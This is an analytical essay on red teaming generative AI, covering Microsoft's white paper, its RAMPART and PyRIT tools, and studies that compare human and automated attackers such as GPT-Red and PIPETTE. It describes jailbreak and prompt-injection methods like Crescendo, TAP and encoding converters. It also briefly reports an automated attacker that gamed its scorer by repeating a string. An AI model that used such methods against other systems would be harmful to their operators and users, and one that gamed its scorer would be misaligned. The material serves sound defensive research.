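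Kaur applies the same reasoning to red teams. If a team's campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time, a failed campaign lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. In Kaur's example, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the team would also break the safe system 90% of the time, its failure provides no evidence about whether the system is safe. A red team's failure to break a system is therefore informative only to the extent that the team breaks unsafe systems more often than safe ones, and the white paper does not give these rates for AIRT.

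### Turning findings into tests

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released RAMPART, an open-source framework built on PyRIT. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* explains that product engineers can use it to turn a red team's finding into an automated test that runs whenever someone changes the code. This puts into practice the white paper's suggestion that red teaming and benchmarking can complement each other. The red team finds a failure, and the engineers write a test with fixed inputs and a fixed pass condition to check whether the failure comes back. A test that starts failing after an update could also show the red team where to look.

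Siva Kumar told Help Net Security, in *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, that Microsoft's incident responders took one reported vulnerability, generated 100 variants of it and used them to check the engineers' repairs. He said the tool they used reduced weeks of expert work to hours. Testing many variants makes it less likely that a repair blocks only the original wording, though variants the engineers had not seen would be a stronger check.

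RAMPART tests for some harms better than others. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, its built-in evaluators check whether an observable event happened, such as the agent calling a tool or using certain words. That works well for catching an agent that emails a file to a stranger, but it would be much harder to write such a check for a tactless reply to a grieving user. RAMPART's most mature tests cover cross-prompt injection.

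Agents behave differently from run to run, so engineers can repeat a test and set a rule such as "this action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs". Microsoft's *CI Integration* gives an example with ten runs, of which at least eight must be safe. An agent that is safe 70% of the time would still pass about 38% of the time. An agent that is safe exactly 80% of the time meets the standard, but an attacker who makes ten independent tries, each with a 20% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

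| Chance that a run is safe | Chance of passing the 8-of-10 test | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 97% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% |
| 90% | 93% | 65% |
| 95% | 99% | 40% |

More runs would fix only part of this problem. If an agent had to be safe in at least 80 of 100 runs to pass, one that is safe 70% of the time would pass less than 2% of the time. But an attacker's odds against an agent that is safe 80% of the time would stay the same, because testing the agent more doesn't change how it behaves.

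The 80% figure is an example, and RAMPART's default requires every run to be safe. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* explains that a lower threshold can still catch an agent that has become worse, even if perfect consistency is unrealistic. That is a sensible use, but meeting such a threshold does not show that the risk is acceptable, especially where one successful attack would expose private data. The guide also states that any unsafe run fails the whole group, which contradicts the 80% rule. Under that stricter rule, an agent that is safe 95% of the time would fail a ten-run test about 40% of the time.

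The number of tries matters just as much when people compare attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, warn that published attack success rates often measure different things. Some studies give an attack one try and others take the best of several, so the same attack could score 20% in one study and 89% in another. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. They also observe that red teaming, traditionally a source of qualitative findings, increasingly produces numbers for comparing systems. Red teaming used this way needs much of the rigor of a benchmark.

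### The charge of security theater

Bullwinkel and colleagues list Feffer and colleagues among the sceptics whose concerns they want to address. The sceptics object that "red teaming" covers so many activities that a company can announce it has done some while revealing little about its product's safety. They argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without protecting them.

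Feffer and colleagues' evidence includes six public red-teaming exercises, one of them Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat. The exercises differed in their goals, teams and resources. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and specific examples were published for only three. Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies disclosed, so they may have missed work done in private. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so they still want companies to do it, but they object to vague claims and poor reporting.

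The white paper answers the complaint about vagueness fairly well. Its ontology gives testers a uniform way to record what they did, and Lesson 3 explicitly denies that red teaming can replace other evaluations. On reporting it does much less. Feffer and colleagues ask that a report state, at a minimum:

- the resources the exercise used;
- whether it succeeded by goals set beforehand;
- what repairs followed;
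- what other evaluations the system went through.

None of the five case studies gives hours, costs, or a success criterion that the testers set in advance, and only the FFmpeg case describes a repair. The white paper gives no benchmark results for the products in these cases. RAMPART could help with success criteria, since engineers have to write down what counts as a pass before they run a test. Outsiders would benefit only if Microsoft published the tests and their results.

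## Human judgment and automated testing

Red teaming involves at least four tasks: choosing which harms to look for, devising attacks, running them at scale and judging the results. In Lessons 4 and 5, Bullwinkel and colleagues divide this work between people and machines, though less sharply than the lessons' titles suggest. They have machines run most of the attacks and help devise them and judge the results. They reserve for people the choice of harms, the design of attacks on whole systems, and judgments that need special knowledge or empathy. They don't claim that people write better attack prompts than machines, so a machine that outdid every human tester at this would not refute Lesson 5.

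### How PyRIT works

A tester who uses PyRIT begins with an objective, such as getting an office assistant to write abuse about a colleague. The tester then builds a test from these components:

1. *Seed prompts* are the starting requests, which can come from a dataset.
2. *Converters* change the form of a seed, for instance by encoding it. A language model can also write variations.
3. An *attack strategy* determines what PyRIT sends next. One strategy, Crescendo, spreads an attack over several turns of conversation. Another, TAP, has a model rewrite the attack in several directions and drops those that score badly.
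4. The *target* is the model or product under test.
5. A *scorer* rates each response, and some strategies use the rating to choose the next attempt.

Testers can add their own techniques and targets if PyRIT lacks the ones they need.

Automation lets a team estimate how often each failure occurs and try many more attacks than testers could type by hand. For example, a hypothetical test with 20 seed prompts, ten converters and five repetitions of each combination would produce 1,000 responses.

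A person still has to check the responses the scorer flags. Suppose ten of the 1,000 responses are harmful, and the scorer catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones. It flags about 59 responses, of which only nine are harmful. A person can read 59 responses much faster than 1,000, so the scorer is useful. But a team that skipped this check would report a failure rate of about 6% when the true rate is 1%.

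PyRIT can also help attackers, because Microsoft has made it public and it can jailbreak a target automatically with an uncensored version of a model such as GPT-4. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this danger and hope that other organisations will use PyRIT to find their own vulnerabilities. They say it has helped AIRT find serious faults faster, but they don't report how much faster or how many faults it found.

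### Expertise, culture and emotion

The white paper gives three reasons for relying on human judgment, the most concrete of which is expertise. Language models can judge simple matters, such as whether a response contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, AIRT relied on specialists to assess content that neither its own staff nor a model could evaluate.

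This argument supports using experts more than people in general, since a tester without medical training may also miss a dangerous error about a drug dose. It may be weaker now than in January 2025, because models have become much better at technical subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no error rates for model judges, so it is hard to tell how much worse than experts they were even then.

"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" begins its case for cultural competence by noting that English dominates training data and safety tests. AIRT tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The developers had done post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, only in English. Even so, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages.

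The Phi-3.5 result is odd support for Lesson 5, because it suggests that safety training in English carries over to other languages better than AIRT expected. But all four languages tested have plenty of text for a model to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues call for more work on languages that have less. They also want red teams to redefine harms for different political and cultural settings. A joke about a religion may be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, and a test translated from English could miss that, so the Phi-3.5 result is better evidence about language than about culture.

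The evidence on emotional intelligence comes from case study 3, in which AIRT examined how chatbots respond to people in distress. Testers held multi-turn conversations in roles including someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended to harm themselves. A poor response could damage a real user's mental health.

AIRT was drafting guidelines for such tests with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The draft had three main parts: the information a tester needs to set up a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour by the system, and the possible harms to the user, sorted by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the chatbots did.

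Good guidelines may reduce the need for human judges. A model could apply their examples to thousands of conversations, while people write the guidelines, check a sample and handle unfamiliar cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have with a system, but they don't compare human judges with model judges. A human tester who plays a grieving person is also guessing how someone who is grieving would react.

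### The strain on testers

Providing human judgment can be hard on testers, who may read or watch large amounts of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams let testers step away when necessary and give them mental health support. They say AIRT draws on research into wellbeing but don't describe the support it offers.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, so testers relied on one another or kept quiet. One engineer said managers gradually moved the screening of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

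Automation could spare testers some of this exposure. Eleven of the interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, and complaints included poor accuracy and a bad fit with the work. One also pointed out that people have to label harmful material before developers can train a tool to recognise it.

The interviews also suggest that employers can waste human judgment. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the software was built, when serious findings were expensive to act on. One tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win. Another participant received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce those terms. Checking answers against such a list takes little judgment, and a machine could do it.

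Ren, Cheon and Li spoke to a small group of people, some of whom they found through other participants. More than half of the group had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The study shows that these problems exist, but not how common they are or whether AIRT has them.

### People against automated attackers

The white paper doesn't compare human attackers with automated ones, but *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) does, using a set of hacking challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most of the challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic search. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning.

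*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) offers a more controlled comparison of human and automated attacks. The researchers broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They held an online competition, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote prompt injections against simulated agents and watched how the agents responded. They also built an automated search in which one language model rewrote earlier attacks, another scored them, and a program kept the most promising.

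People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the same scenarios, each combining a task, a model and usually a defence. For each one, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 tries at each.

This comparison favours the people, because many participants attacked each scenario while the search ran only once. If 300 people each had a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the search would do considerably better with several independent runs.

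The researchers also compared the automated search with individual participants. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants put more effort into some scenarios than others. A large crowd found weaknesses that one automated run missed, but the results don't show that a typical human tester is better than the search.

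By July 2026, OpenAI had a much stronger automated attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it alongside a varied group of defender models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The training took about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the later stages of training a production model.

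To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. They removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against the competition's defender, GPT-5.1. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

The 13% figure for humans and the 100% in the earlier study measure different things. Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, whereas the earlier study counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. Most individual attempts in the earlier competition also failed. In one challenge against GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions worked.

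GPT-Red could also try its attacks on the defender before submitting one. This practice probably explains part of its success, because GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human average when it had to write a single attack without practice, and did much better when it could practise. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both could practise.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it missed. GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so its ability is least certain in the kind of extended conversation that AIRT examined in case study 3.

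Automated testing can also find new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their automated search, but GPT-Red developed a style of attack that was new when OpenAI found it. Others discovered it independently at about the same time. GPT-Red also achieved all three goals that the researchers set for an attack on an AI-run vending machine in their office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

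OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every human-written attack in the competition dataset. That is a clear improvement, but people wrote those attacks for an older model. People who could study GPT-5.6 and adapt their attacks to it would be a harder test.

### Unfamiliar goals and repeated attacks

An automated attacker can be strong on the goals it was trained on and much weaker on others. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and their NVIDIA colleagues trained a small language model to write attacks for goals described in plain English. They kept some goals out of its training to see whether its skill would carry over to them.

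| Goals | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 33.89% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar | 20.87% | 29.35% |

The fall from 85% to about 29% overstates the difference between familiar and unfamiliar goals, because the researchers scored the two groups differently. A language model judged attacks on the familiar goals, while fixed programs checked for specific signs of success on the unfamiliar ones. Some unfamiliar goals had a success rate of zero because the process that prepared the attacker's instructions had changed the goal, so the program was checking for something the attacker was no longer trying to do.

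Comparing each rate with the one before training is safer, because the scoring method is the same within each row. Training multiplied the success rate by about 2.5 on familiar goals and 1.4 on unfamiliar ones. Another version of the model reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals. The skill carries over only partly, which matters for a red team looking for new kinds of harm.

A high success rate can also hide a lack of variety. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) examines two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, whose successful attacks developers can use to train a more resistant agent. Against one small model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

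The larger collection produced the weaker defence. He and his colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. Under the strongest, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) and the other copy in 11 (27.5%). With so few tasks, the gap could be partly luck, but Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

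He and colleagues blame the result partly on repetition. An automated attacker that finds a trick that works can keep earning rewards by rewording it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, so a new wording can count as a new attack. OpenAI had already noted in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that did not work.

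This finding qualifies Lesson 4. PyRIT's converters can turn one seed into hundreds of prompts, but those prompts may all test the same weakness. A team that counts prompts, or even successful attacks, could badly overestimate how much of the risk it has covered.

Automated methods can also make attacks more varied without human testers. PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, breaks successful attacks into reusable components and gives the attacker an extra reward for a success that earlier components cannot explain. Against agents trained this way, attacks that adapted over many attempts succeeded at most 10% of the time. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar narrowing in the range of attacks when they trained an attacker against a single defender, and got more variety by using several.

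### What machines have taken over

PyRIT had already automated much of the work of running attacks. The newer results show that much of the work of devising them can be automated too, at least for prompt injection, where the goal is fixed, the attacker can try repeatedly and a program can often check for success. A team with access to an attacker as strong as GPT-Red has little reason to pay people to write routine injections one at a time. Most teams lack the computing power to train such an attacker, and they still need people to look for kinds of attack it misses.

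None of these experiments tests whether machines can choose which harms matter, because the researchers set the goals that the attackers pursued. The evidence that people are better at choosing is mostly anecdotal. For example, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teamers working on GPT-4o's voice features found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. An attacker rewarded only for reaching a set goal would get no reward for finding this.

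The evidence on judging results is also narrow. Much of it, like RAMPART's built-in checks, concerns actions that a program can detect rather than the tone of a reply. Even simple scoring can go wrong, as in one experiment by Nasr and colleagues where an automated attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, which showed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand and concluded that model judges can be unreliable.

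These experiments show that machines can now do much of the attacking. But they don't compare model judges with doctors, native speakers or counsellors, so they leave the white paper's three reasons for human judgment largely untested.

### Expertise from outside Microsoft

In July 2026, Microsoft sought some of this expertise outside the company. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) and gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. It said that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist knowledge, several languages and familiarity with particular regions, and that no company's own team has all of these.

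This goes further than Lesson 5, which recommended specialists and people from different cultures but did not say that a company must look outside for them. It also responds to one of the white paper's open questions, how to adapt red teaming to other languages and cultures, for which the paper suggested drawing on people from many backgrounds.

The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs can pursue their own research and don't have to test products for Microsoft. Some are studying how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others are studying how AI can help defenders. In the other part of EXTRA, Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who can join red teaming exercises that need knowledge of a particular language, culture or technical field.
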